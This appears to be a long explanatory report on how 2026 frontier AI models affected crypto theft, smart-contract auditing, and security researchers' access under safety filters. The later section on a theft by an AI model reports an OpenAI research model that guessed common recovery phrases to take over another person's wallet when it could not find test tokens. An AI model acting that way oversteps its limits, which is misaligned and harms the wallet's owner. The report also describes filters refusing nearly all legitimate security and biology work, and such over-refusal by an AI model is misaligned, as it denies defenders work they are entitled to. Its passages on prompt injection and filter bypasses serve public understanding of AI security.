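At $100 per search, an attacker loses money on both contracts. At $1.22, the larger one becomes worth attacking, and at $0.36 the smaller one does too. Dedic's reasoning therefore holds up, although his "basically zero" fits the cost of one search much better than the cost of a successful attack, which includes more than a thousand failed searches.

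The exact thresholds are uncertain. With only two successes, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The rate probably also differs between contracts, since large protocols can afford better audits. If several attackers search the same contracts, only the first to exploit a flaw gets the money.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) found a similar threshold with older models. Its system exploited 63% of 27 known cases, at up to $3.59 per attempt. Assuming that one contract in a thousand has such a flaw, the paper calculated that attacks become profitable when an exploit yields about $6,000. At that yield, the expected revenue per attempt is 0.001 × 0.63 × $6,000 = $3.78, just above the cost of the most expensive attempts.

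Attackers don't need the best model. In the exploit test by Huang and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case, while Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. DeepSeek would be the better buy for someone attacking thousands of small contracts, and Anthropic's filters would not apply to it.

### Do auditors gain as much?

A contract's owner faces the same condition as an attacker, except that the funds at stake are a loss the search could prevent. When the cost of a search falls from $1.22 to $0.36, checking the $1,000 contract becomes worthwhile for its owner too.

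Gervais and Zhou were more pessimistic. They calculated that defenders need about $60,000 at stake to break even, ten times as much as attackers. But the defenders in their model include outsiders who report flaws for a bounty. If the bounty is a tenth of the funds at risk, an outsider needs ten times as much money at stake to earn what an attacker would. A protocol's own team saves the full amount, so it doesn't have this disadvantage.

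Bankless' *Is DeFi's Security Model Broken?* quotes Manuel Aráoz, the OpenZeppelin co-founder who called all of DeFi unsafe, as arguing that defenders are at a disadvantage because they must fix every bug while attackers need only one. AI models are still far from finding every bug. When Peng and colleagues reran the detection part of EVMbench, the best agent found 47.5% of the flaws.

Fixing flaws is harder still. Huang and colleagues accepted a fix only if it stopped the original attack and left ordinary transactions working. GPT-5.5 managed this in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but it nearly always broke the contract for legitimate users too, so only 1.1% of its fixes passed. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in the study were designed to let developers replace the code after launch.

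Some contracts have no active owner, so cheap audits don't help them. When Xiao and colleagues tried to report the two flaws their scan found, one developer didn't reply, and they found no way to contact the other.

For projects with active developers, AI can already catch a useful share of mistakes. Peng and colleagues tested AI agents on 22 contracts that thieves later exploited, and nearly every agent found the flaw in six of them. A cheap scan before launch might well have prevented those thefts. No agent found the flaw in four others, so the researchers recommend using AI for a first pass and then having human auditors look for mistakes that depend on how a particular protocol works.

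The auditing firm zkSecurity, which has its own AI auditor, says nearly all auditors now use AI to understand code, find vulnerabilities and prepare demonstrations of them. Nethermind's *NM-0891* (2026), an April audit of another Mellow contract, lists the firm's tool AuditAgent among the methods used.

The Zcash flaw shows what an expert can find with the help of an AI model. Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April to look for flaws. He found this one on 29 May, a day after the release of Opus 4.8, using the model and his own auditing software. The flaw had been there since May 2022, and leading cryptographers had missed it, according to Unchained's *AI-Assisted Audit Uncovers Critical Zcash Orchard Vulnerability*. Developers completed a fix within days. It's hard to say how much the model contributed, since Hornby is a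 specialist and, as CryptoSlate notes, Zcash hasn't independently verified its role.

### Would attackers go for keys and websites instead?

Egorov's forecast concerns attacks that work even when a contract has no flaws. Many projects control their contracts through a multisig, a shared wallet that moves funds only when, say, three of five keyholders sign. An attacker who gets three keys can do whatever the project's team can. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters outside code that a project's website loads, so that the site asks visitors to sign transactions that benefit the attacker.

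Egorov presumably used "true DeFi" to mean protocols in which nobody holds keys that could move users' deposits. An attacker would gain little by stealing the keys of the team behind such a protocol, and users could avoid a compromised website by dealing with the contract directly. But most people use the website, and the Badger theft showed how much they can lose that way.

The forecast was fairly safe, because such attacks already caused most losses. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* attributes 88% of the $764 million lost in the second quarter to operational failures, and Fable 5 came out only three weeks before that quarter ended.

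It is also in tension with Egorov's reassurance. Attackers often reach keys and websites through browsers, laptops and servers, which run the kind of ordinary software where Mythos models have their largest advantage. If Egorov is right about where attackers will turn, a DeFi project could have good reason to worry about Mythos-class models even if its contracts are no easier to break than before.

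## Did thefts from crypto protocols rise after the release?

Thefts rose after the release. Losses were more than 50% higher in the third quarter of 2026, when Fable 5 was back on sale, than in the second, and in October thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft ever. However, losses had already grown at about the same rate in the second quarter, most of which came before the release. Thieves took most of the money by compromising people and keys, and nobody seems to have publicly tied a theft to Fable 5.

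### The April thefts

Crypto projects lost about $630 million in April 2026, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026). Nearly all of it was stolen from two projects, Drift and KelpDAO. The security firm Hacken attributes both thefts to North Korean operators.

Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. A council of keyholders controlled it through a multisig, and the attackers went after the council:

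1. They spent about six months deceiving its members.
2. They obtained transactions that members had signed in advance. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, but an option called a durable nonce keeps it valid until somebody submits it.
3. They created a fake token and used it to inflate a price that the protocol relied on.
4. On 1 April they submitted the signed transactions and emptied the protocol's vaults of about $285 million in roughly twelve minutes.

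Drift's multisig had no timelock, which is a compulsory delay between the approval of a transaction and its execution. A timelock would have given the team a chance to stop the theft.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by deposits of ether. The token moves between blockchains over a bridge, which releases tokens on one chain after confirming that somebody has given up the same amount on another. KelpDAO's bridge relied on a single verifier, run by the infrastructure provider LayerZero, to confirm transfers. On 18 April attackers fed that verifier false data, and the bridge released about 116,500 unbacked rsETH. The attackers used these tokens as collateral on Aave to borrow ether, which they kept. They took about $292 million in all and left about $177 million of bad debt. A second, independent verifier might have caught the forged transfer.

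Hacken says a conventional code audit would not have caught either weakness. Fable 5 cannot have played any part, because it was released two months later. Drift lost its money six days before Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview.

### How much did contract bugs cost?

Hacken counted 67 thefts in the second quarter, totaling $764 million. Bugs in smart contracts caused 44 of the thefts but only about 11% of the losses.

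| Cause of theft, second quarter of 2026 | Thefts | Total loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract bugs | 44 | $87.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Everything else | 23 | $676.3 million | $29.4 million |
| Everything else, without Drift and KelpDAO | 21 | $99.3 million | $4.7 million |

Thefts without a contract bug were on average about fifteen times as large as thefts with one. Most of that gap comes from the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, but excluding those two, thefts without a contract bug were still more than twice as large on average. The largest loss from a contract bug alone was $18.4 million, at Rhea Finance.

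Losses from contract bugs had also fallen. Hacken put them at $263.1 million in the second quarter of 2025, three times the figure for the same quarter a year later. Losses from compromised keys and infrastructure more than doubled over the same period.

These figures provide almost no evidence about Fable 5's effect, because the model was online for only three days of the quarter. At the quarter's average pace, about two of the 67 thefts would have fallen in those three days by chance. Humanity Protocol lost about $31 million on release day, 9 June, but its attackers had infected a device with malware and stolen a private key, a method thieves used long before Mythos-class models existed. A trading bot known as JaredFromSubway and the Taiko network also lost money through contract bugs, on 20 and 22 June respectively, but Anthropic had already taken the model offline by then.

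### Why do trackers' totals differ?

The security firm CertiK (2026) counted 344 incidents in the first half of the year, with losses of about $1.3 billion. Flaws in code caused 204 of the incidents and $151.6 million of the losses, or about $743,000 each. The other 140 incidents cost $8.3 million each on average. Hacken's two quarters add up to a similar total, about $1.25 billion, but the trackers can still differ considerably in their details, for several reasons:

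- They count different crimes. CertiK includes 63 cases of phishing, in which a criminal tricks somebody into handing over funds or access. These cost $366.3 million, more than a quarter of its total, and a tracker that followed only attacks on protocols would leave most of them out.
- They miss different small thefts. Half of CertiK's incidents cost less than $138,703. A tracker that missed fifty of those would report a seventh fewer incidents, though its total would fall by less than 1%.
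- They value losses differently. The operator of JaredFromSubway put its loss at about $15 million, but Hacken gives an independently verified figure of about $7.5 million. Using the lower figure would cut Hacken's quarterly total for contract bugs by 9%.
- They date thefts differently. Hacken first counted Drift in the first quarter and later moved it to the second. That one change shifted $285 million.
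- Some subtract money that victims got back, or that companies froze before the thieves could spend it.

Sorting thefts by cause is even harder. Hacken attributed 88% of second-quarter losses to operational failures, almost twice the 45% that DefiLlama attributed to compromised keys or access controls. The Drift and KelpDAO thefts made up three-quarters of Hacken's total, so DefiLlama probably put one of them in another category. CertiK lists both thefts as the main drivers of its $444.5 million in losses from wallet compromises, but together they come to $576 million.

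A change in one tracker's figures over time is better evidence than a comparison between trackers, as long as the tracker hasn't changed its methods.

### Was the alarm false?

In July, Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called fears of a "hackpocalypse" a "false alarm". By his figures, incidents were at a record high, but the median loss had dropped below $500,000, from more than $2 million in 2025. He also said thieves were taking less money per month than the year before, even counting the April thefts.

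Hacken's data support him on the monthly rate. Losses averaged about $208 million a month in the first half of 2026, compared with about $333 million a month in 2025. But the 2025 figure includes the theft of about $1.45 billion from the exchange Bybit. Excluding that theft, the 2025 average was about $213 million, nearly the same as in 2026. CertiK compared only the first halves of the two years and found that losses excluding Bybit had risen by 28%.

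The median loss is weaker evidence, because cheap attacks could lower it. Suppose that thieves rob five protocols of $2 million each in one year. The next year they do the same and also rob ten tiny protocols of $100,000 each. The median loss falls from $2 million to $100,000, even though three times as many protocols lose money and total losses rise by 10%. In June, Simon Dedic had predicted roughly this pattern of many more thefts, most of them small.

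CertiK counted 281 incidents other than phishing in the first half of 2026, up 32% from 213 a year earlier. This rise seems consistent with Qureshi's record. CertiK's total barely changed, from 345 to 344, because phishing cases fell from 132 to 63.

Qureshi was right to say in July that no disaster had happened, but his figures don't rule out that attacks were getting cheaper. Whatever caused the extra incidents began before the public could use Fable 5.

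### Can anyone tell whether a thief used AI?

Stephen Ajayi, who leads offensive security engineering at Hacken, partly agreed with Qureshi. He told Cointelegraph that the "hackpocalypse" story was overstated if it meant AI had replaced stolen keys, weak infrastructure and human error as the main causes of losses. He added, "I would not confuse 'not dominant yet' with 'not coming.'" He thought the hype was ahead of the incident data, but that AI's capabilities were catching up quickly.

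Ajayi lists three ways in which attackers already use language models:

- They run phishing and impersonation on a large scale.
- They search contracts already in use for documented types of flaws.
- They have models write scripts that speed up the development of exploits.

All three save attackers time, but none has yet been shown to produce a new type of attack. Hacken also found that its data did not support the claim that new flagship models explained the number of thefts in the second quarter. Investigators had not traced any of the quarter's exploits to AI tools.

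Some thieves may still have used them. Natalie Newson, a senior blockchain investigator at CertiK, told Cointelegraph that it can be hard to prove whether somebody used AI to find an exploit. A blockchain records the transactions of a theft but not how the thief prepared it, and a script produces the same transactions whether a person or a model wrote it. Better evidence might be on the thief's computer or in an AI company's records. Anthropic might be able to match a theft to a conversation using its 30-day record of Mythos-class traffic. A thief who ran an open-weight model on their own machines would leave no such record.

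Newson therefore looks for changes in attackers' behaviour. CertiK recorded 73 thefts through flaws in code that had been in use for at least a year in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled. Newson takes this as a sign that AI is helping attackers examine far more code.

Other causes could have contributed. There are more old contracts every year, and a theft from one may prompt other thieves to look at similar ones. Old contracts are also easy to neglect. Hacken explains that when a project moves to a new version, it typically removes the old contracts from its website but leaves them running on the blockchain, sometimes with users' money still inside. Audits, monitoring and bug bounties then cover only the new version. Raydium, an exchange on Solana, had switched off deposits to its old contracts on its website, but anyone could still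 call the contracts directly, and the exchange lost $1.34 million.

Another possible sign, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, is the $36.7 million stolen from protocols that had never published verified source code. Anyone can still see such a contract's bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs, but reading it is slow and tedious for people. Sully Hanif of Chainalysis warns that attackers are using language models to work out what the bytecode does. If so, keeping source code private protects a project less than it used to.

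The link to AI is clearer in fraud, where victims may keep the fake video or voice that deceived them. Chainalysis found that crypto scams using AI took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for other scams. AI may not explain the whole difference, since large criminal groups may be more likely to buy AI tools.

Attackers can also target AI systems. Hacken reports what it calls the first case of prompt injection (planting instructions in material that an AI system reads) causing a malicious crypto transaction. The case involved about $174,000.

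### What happened after Fable 5 came back?

The third quarter was the first full quarter in which Fable 5 was on sale. The table combines quarterly figures from Hacken with monthly figures from PeckShield, another security firm. PeckShield counts only hacks it considers major, so the two firms' incident counts are not comparable.

| Period in 2026 | Tracker | Losses | Incidents | Was Fable 5 on sale? |
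| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | Hacken | $483 million | not given | No |
| Second quarter | Hacken | $764 million | 67 | 9 to 12 June only |
| Third quarter | Hacken | $1.18 billion | 107 | Yes |
| October | PeckShield | $6.48 billion | 56 | Yes |
| November | PeckShield | $269 million | 64 | Yes |

By Hacken's count, losses rose by 54% in the third quarter after rising by 58% in the second, so the growth did not speed up when the model came back. Quarterly totals also vary widely. They fell by half in both the second and third quarters of 2025.

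Another count, in EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026), puts third-quarter losses at $1.28 billion. Losses grew at nearly the same rate in both counts, but the number of thefts rose by 60% in Hacken's and by only 21%, from 222 to 268, in the other. Cheaper attacks should show up first as more thefts, so Hacken's figures fit that explanation well, while the other count fits it only weakly.

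PeckShield put September's losses at $766 million, more than half of the quarter's total, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026). The quarter's two largest thefts had different causes. The exchange Bitget lost $387.5 million from its wallets, although its private keys remained intact. Liquid Network, a system for moving bitcoin, lost 4,000 bitcoins, worth about $320 million, through a bug in the software it runs on. The thieves returned $285 million after negotiations.

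The Liquid theft shows that a flaw in code can still cause large losses. It involved more than three times as much money as all the contract bugs in Hacken's second-quarter count combined. The bug was in Elements, the software that runs the network itself. A Mythos-class model would have been useful to the thieves against ordinary software like this, but that is no evidence that they had one.

The Binance theft accounted for most of October's losses. CertiK put the month's total at about $6.5 billion, of which companies had frozen or returned $3.03 billion. Qureshi's point about lower monthly losses therefore no longer held. Without the Binance theft, PeckShield's total for October would have been less than $200 million, below the monthly average for the second quarter. The theft brought CertiK's total for the year so far to a record of about $9.2 billion, as 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄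 10月單月65億美元* (2026) reports.

Losses then fell sharply in November. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses, of which $207.6 million came from eleven wallet breaches. Everything else, including contract bugs, cost about $61 million. The biggest victim was a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which lost about $133 million, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026).

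In June, Michael Egorov forecast that attackers would target keys and other operational weak points, and the October and November losses mostly fit that forecast. The April thefts also appear to fit it, but they cannot test it because they happened before he made it.

None of these totals can isolate the effect of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and capable models from other companies were on sale throughout, so a thief in August might have used one of those, a bypass of Fable 5's filters, or no AI at all. There is also no similar group of crypto projects that attackers with Fable 5 couldn't reach to show how many thefts to expect without it. Anthropic had switched the model off from 12 June to 1 July, but that period is too short for a useful comparison. At the second quarter's average pace, there would have been only about fourteen thefts in that time, too few to distinguish a moderate change from chance.

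### What part did AI play in the Binance theft?

Binance published its own account on 3 November, which Greig (2026) describes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. The campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance found the malware and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer and others on the team.

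In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer. During the second interview they asked the engineer to download an assignment, which contained malicious code that Binance's security software missed. The attackers took over two more devices from 20 October and reached critical wallet tools by 29 October. They used an internal service that signs transactions to send out almost $400 million. Binance began to investigate, but the attackers moved another $1.4 billion in bitcoin soon afterwards, and the total reached $6.34 billion. The company said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access during the attack.

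The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. North Korea denied any role.

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. AI products therefore appear in this account both as bait for an engineer and as an internal company tool that the attackers took over. Neither use shows that an AI model planned the attack or found a flaw for the attackers to exploit.

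Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had directly carried out the attack. But he argued that its speed and the way the thieves spread the money over thousands of wallets suggested they were at least using AI to improve their methods. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets and found that the thieves moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

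That is too fast for someone working by hand, but an ordinary script could do it. Months of preparation can also make a theft look very fast at the end, as happened at Drift. Roberts may well be right that the attackers used AI at some point, since many programmers now do, but the speed is weak evidence that they did.

### A theft by an AI model

The clearest public case of an AI model taking cryptocurrency by itself involved OpenAI. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) describes the company's October report that one of its internal research models had gained access to somebody else's wallet in June. The model needed test tokens for an assignment and couldn't find any, so it tried common recovery phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet's keys can be recreated, until it found a vulnerable wallet. It considered the ethics of using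 the wallet and then used it.

Schenck calls this a minor theft. OpenAI's report refers to a "test cryptocurrency wallet", so the tokens may have had no market value. The model exploited a badly chosen recovery phrase rather than a flaw in a smart contract, so revoking approvals or using only audited applications would not have protected the wallet's owner. OpenAI could tie the incident to a model because it was running the model and could examine its reasoning. Investigators of an ordinary crypto theft usually have only the transactions.

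## Why did security researchers say the safeguards blocked their work?

Within days of the launch, security researchers complained that Fable 5 kept redirecting their requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had chosen to block many harmless requests because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. The filters have since loosened considerably, though some legitimate security work still needs special permission.

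### What did researchers complain about?

TechCrunch gathered complaints during launch week. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security team X-Force said the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, said the model treated a request for secure code as a cybersecurity matter, but he defended starting with strict filters and loosening them later.

OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a Reddit post by someone whose every question was "getting flagged down to 4.8", although the work was software security research unrelated to hacking. The writer suspected Anthropic of trying to lure researchers into paying for the model after 22 June, when subscriptions were due to stop including it. That would be an odd strategy, since people who only get answers from Opus have little reason to pay for Fable.

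Other blocks involved no security work. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists a bug report from a user who wanted help editing the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". The biology filter made similar mistakes. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude switched to Opus 4.8 before answering its reporter's question about how cancer misinformation spreads online.

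These stories don't show how common the problem was, because people are more likely to post about a block than about a request that went through. But an outside test suggests the researchers weren't exaggerating much. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says on a help page that the model can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates".

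Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* likewise said the filters seemed quite sensitive and could frustrate users, but maintained that Anthropic was within its rights to impose them and consistent in doing so.

### Why can't a filter tell defence from attack?

A developer and a thief may both paste in the same piece of code and ask, in exactly the same words, whether it has a flaw that would let one customer read another's files. The correct answer is the same for both, though the developer needs it to fix the flaw and the thief to steal the files. Even a request for a working exploit can be innocent, because software maintainers often want proof that a reported flaw is real before they spend time on it.

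Palmiotti's and Suiche's cases probably have similar explanations. Posts on security blogs often describe an attack in detail and include code for it, and the classifiers check everything the model reads. Someone who asks for secure code may have to name the attacks it should withstand, which makes the request look like a question about attacks.

Anthropic's wide safety margin adds to the problem, because a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get past the classifiers. Anthropic says the margin also makes bypasses less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the filter may only get answers to questions inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

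The following invented figures show what a wider margin costs. Suppose that users send 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 come from attackers.

| Filter setting | Attackers' requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 30 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Medium | 10 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Strict | 1 of 100 | 4,950 of 9,900 |

The strict setting stops nine more of the attackers' requests than the medium setting but blocks 3,960 more harmless ones, or 440 for each additional attack request stopped. If a missed attack request does $10,000 of damage on average, the strict setting is worthwhile only if each wrongful block costs a defender less than about $23.

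The fallback reduces that disruption, because a developer with a routine question still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. It helps less with exploits, which Opus 4.8 writes far less reliably than Fable 5. Opus also has its own filters, which block exploit work and the development of offensive tools by default, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A researcher whose request for a test exploit is blocked on Fable 5 might therefore be blocked again on Opus.

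Anthropic could reduce false positives by choosing a more lenient setting, which would let more attacks through, or by building a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes time. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. On launch day, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and told Fortune (2026) that it knew the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

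The realistic alternative in June was probably a later release, not a more precise filter. The researchers who complained had not lost anything, since they could still use Opus 4.8 and few had previously had access to a Mythos-class model. But they had reason to feel misled if they had signed up for the security skills that the launch publicity described.

### How can fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the filters?

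Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions could be accurate even if the model refused nearly 100% of security work, because security workers are a small share of users. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| Users | Sessions | Share of sessions with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security workers | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 2% | 196 |
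| All users | 10,000 | 3.9% | 386 |

In this example Anthropic could truthfully report a rate below 5% even though nearly every security worker's session hit the filters.

Vals AI's scores show the same effect with real data, because its overall index barely reflects a large drop that the filters caused on one benchmark. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the index when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

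Other testers got rates in between, depending on what they asked. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

The blogger cozypet points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that counting sessions also hides a difference between short chats and long jobs. In a long job the model may make hundreds of requests, each of which could trip the filter. If each request has a 0.1% chance of tripping it, a chat with three requests has about a 0.3% chance of a fallback, while an automated job with 500 requests has a 39% chance. These figures assume that requests are independent, which isn't quite true of real ones. After a fallback in the Claude apps, the conversation stays on Opus, so one false alarm early in a job can affect everything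 that follows. A user who pays twice the price of Opus to have Fable 5 check a large codebase overnight might find that Opus did most of the work.

### How could professionals get around the filters in June?

An AI company can tell defenders from attackers more reliably if it checks who its users are. When Fable 5 came out, security workers had three main options that relied on such checks, but none removed the filters from Fable 5 itself.

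Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was free, and the company aimed to decide on applications within two business days. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic approved one researcher three hours after the filters blocked them, shortly before Fable 5's launch. The newsletter's impression was that applicants did well if they belonged to a known organisation and had public work, such as conference talks or published vulnerabilities. That would favour established researchers over people who are new to the field or whose employers keep their work confidential.

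The programme covered only Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable models. An approved researcher could develop exploits with fewer interruptions on Opus 4.8 but still faced the full filters on Fable 5, so they had little reason to use it for security work. Customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI couldn't join. *Cyber Use Case*, an early Anthropic application form, also excluded organisations whose contracts barred Anthropic from storing their data. These organisations could later join by setting up a separate workspace where storage was allowed. Anthropic warned that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake.

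Most of the researchers who complained would probably have preferred Mythos 5, but only the 200 or so organisations in Project Glasswing could use it, and Anthropic was adding members in consultation with the US government. At launch, the company promised a broader programme that security organisations could apply to, but gave no date.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was similar to Anthropic's verification programme. It loosened the filters on OpenAI's models for people and organisations that verified their identity, so a researcher whom Fable 5 blocked could try the same task with a GPT model.

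### Did the July classifier slow defenders down?

The filters became stricter before they loosened. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned in July also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Debugging is hard to separate from security research. For example, a developer may trace a crash to code that reads past the end of a block of memory, and that mistake may also be a vulnerability.

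Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, criticised the change in July. She set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for reporting and handling vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she welcomed the model's return but wrote that "routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense". Her argument goes roughly like this:

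1. Defenders who trip the new classifier get a weaker model and find fewer flaws.
2. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they can't get around the classifier.
3. Attackers can use open-weight models, foreign models or other American models, so the filters don't slow them down.
4. The filters therefore weaken only the defending side.

She did not want to abolish all filters, only those most likely to trip up defenders and drive up computing costs.

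Anthropic's own tests support her third point for the reported bypass. The company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration in the report.

However, the same result weakens her first point. If Opus 4.8 can find these flaws, a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 can find them too. Fable 5's filters matter most for harder tasks, where the underlying model is much better than the alternatives, and on those tasks they hold back attackers as well as defenders. The filters would hurt defenders more only if attackers were better at getting around them. This is possible, since criminals can try bypasses and buy stolen accounts, while a hospital's security team will mostly follow the rules.

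Moussouris also cited two earlier sets of export controls. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. Later she served on the US delegation that renegotiated controls on hacking software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. As first written, those rules would have required licences for sharing urgent information about attacks and flaws. These are good examples of controls that hurt defenders, but encryption mainly protects the people who use it. There is more reason to restrict a model that writes exploits, because it is directly useful for attacks.

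She added that "the bugs are" the danger, not the models' capabilities. A bug does exist whether or not a model can find it, but one that only a few experts could exploit becomes more dangerous when anyone can exploit it for a few dollars. That was the crypto founders' whole concern.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the July classifier slowed defenders. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocked, and Moussouris gave no figures. Her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, so she knows the work firsthand but also has a financial interest in how urgent it looks.

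### How did Anthropic respond?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Moussouris by name. When it brought Fable 5 back, it promised to reduce false positives. Over the next four months, it widened access to Mythos models and loosened the public filters.

On 21 August, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from letting users talk to a model directly, because they can try to steer it towards an attack. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. The company therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products, and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

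This partly addressed Moussouris's point about organisations that would never qualify for Mythos 5. But Claude Security was open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, so it did not help freelance researchers.

The public filters became looser in September with Fable 5.1, but those that remained still lowered the model's performance. The software company Waxell noted that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works on a computer's command line. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for trusted users, scored 60.9%. Waxell also pointed out that companies relying on the filters to screen their own staff's requests would now get less screening and had no control over the change.

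Anthropic's access programme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, changed most in October. All three tiers now include Mythos models. The middle tier allows penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has authorised in order to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
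| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | None |

Independent bug hunters can now use a Mythos model after showing a government photo ID and describing their work, an option they did not have in June. Pseudonymous white-hat hackers in crypto can also apply, but they must tell Anthropic who they are.

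The programme still leaves out several groups:

- Individuals who develop exploits can't get Red Team Access, however experienced they are.
- A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.
- Firms need a second approval to work on their clients' code. This would apply to smart contract auditors, whose main business is reviewing other people's contracts.
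- Companies can't yet offer customers a product that lets them prompt the model themselves.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also said that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because somebody might pass the capabilities on. The company would also consider whether an applicant's government could compel access, which may rule out honest defenders in some countries.

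Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing across the Claude apps, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks concerned one of these two subjects, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of the Fable 5.1 blocks to give an overall fall of 55%.

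Some users had already seen about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1. If both reductions applied in full to the same person, 100 blocks with Fable 5 would have become 40 with Fable 5.1 and 16 with Fable 5.2. This is a rough guide, because Anthropic may have measured the two reductions differently.

Blocks could have fallen because Anthropic chose a more lenient setting or because the classifiers got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, which would mean the classifiers improved. But this is the company's own assessment, and it hasn't said what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

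Except in July, Anthropic did roughly what Suiche preferred, which was to start strict and loosen the safeguards later. Anthropic now says that nobody needs verification for everyday secure development, which should cover requests like the one he described. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, so people who do either for a living need Red Team Access. Anthropic says reviews for that access are currently taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

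## Why did security leaders object when the US government cut off the model?

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest within four days of the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They argued that the bypass that prompted the order gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and that the shutdown would hurt defenders most.

Public evidence supports the security leaders' account of what the people who found the bypass demonstrated. It doesn't show whether the same bypass would have worked for more dangerous tasks, because nobody seems to have published the report that describes it.

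### How did a test at Amazon lead to the shutdown?

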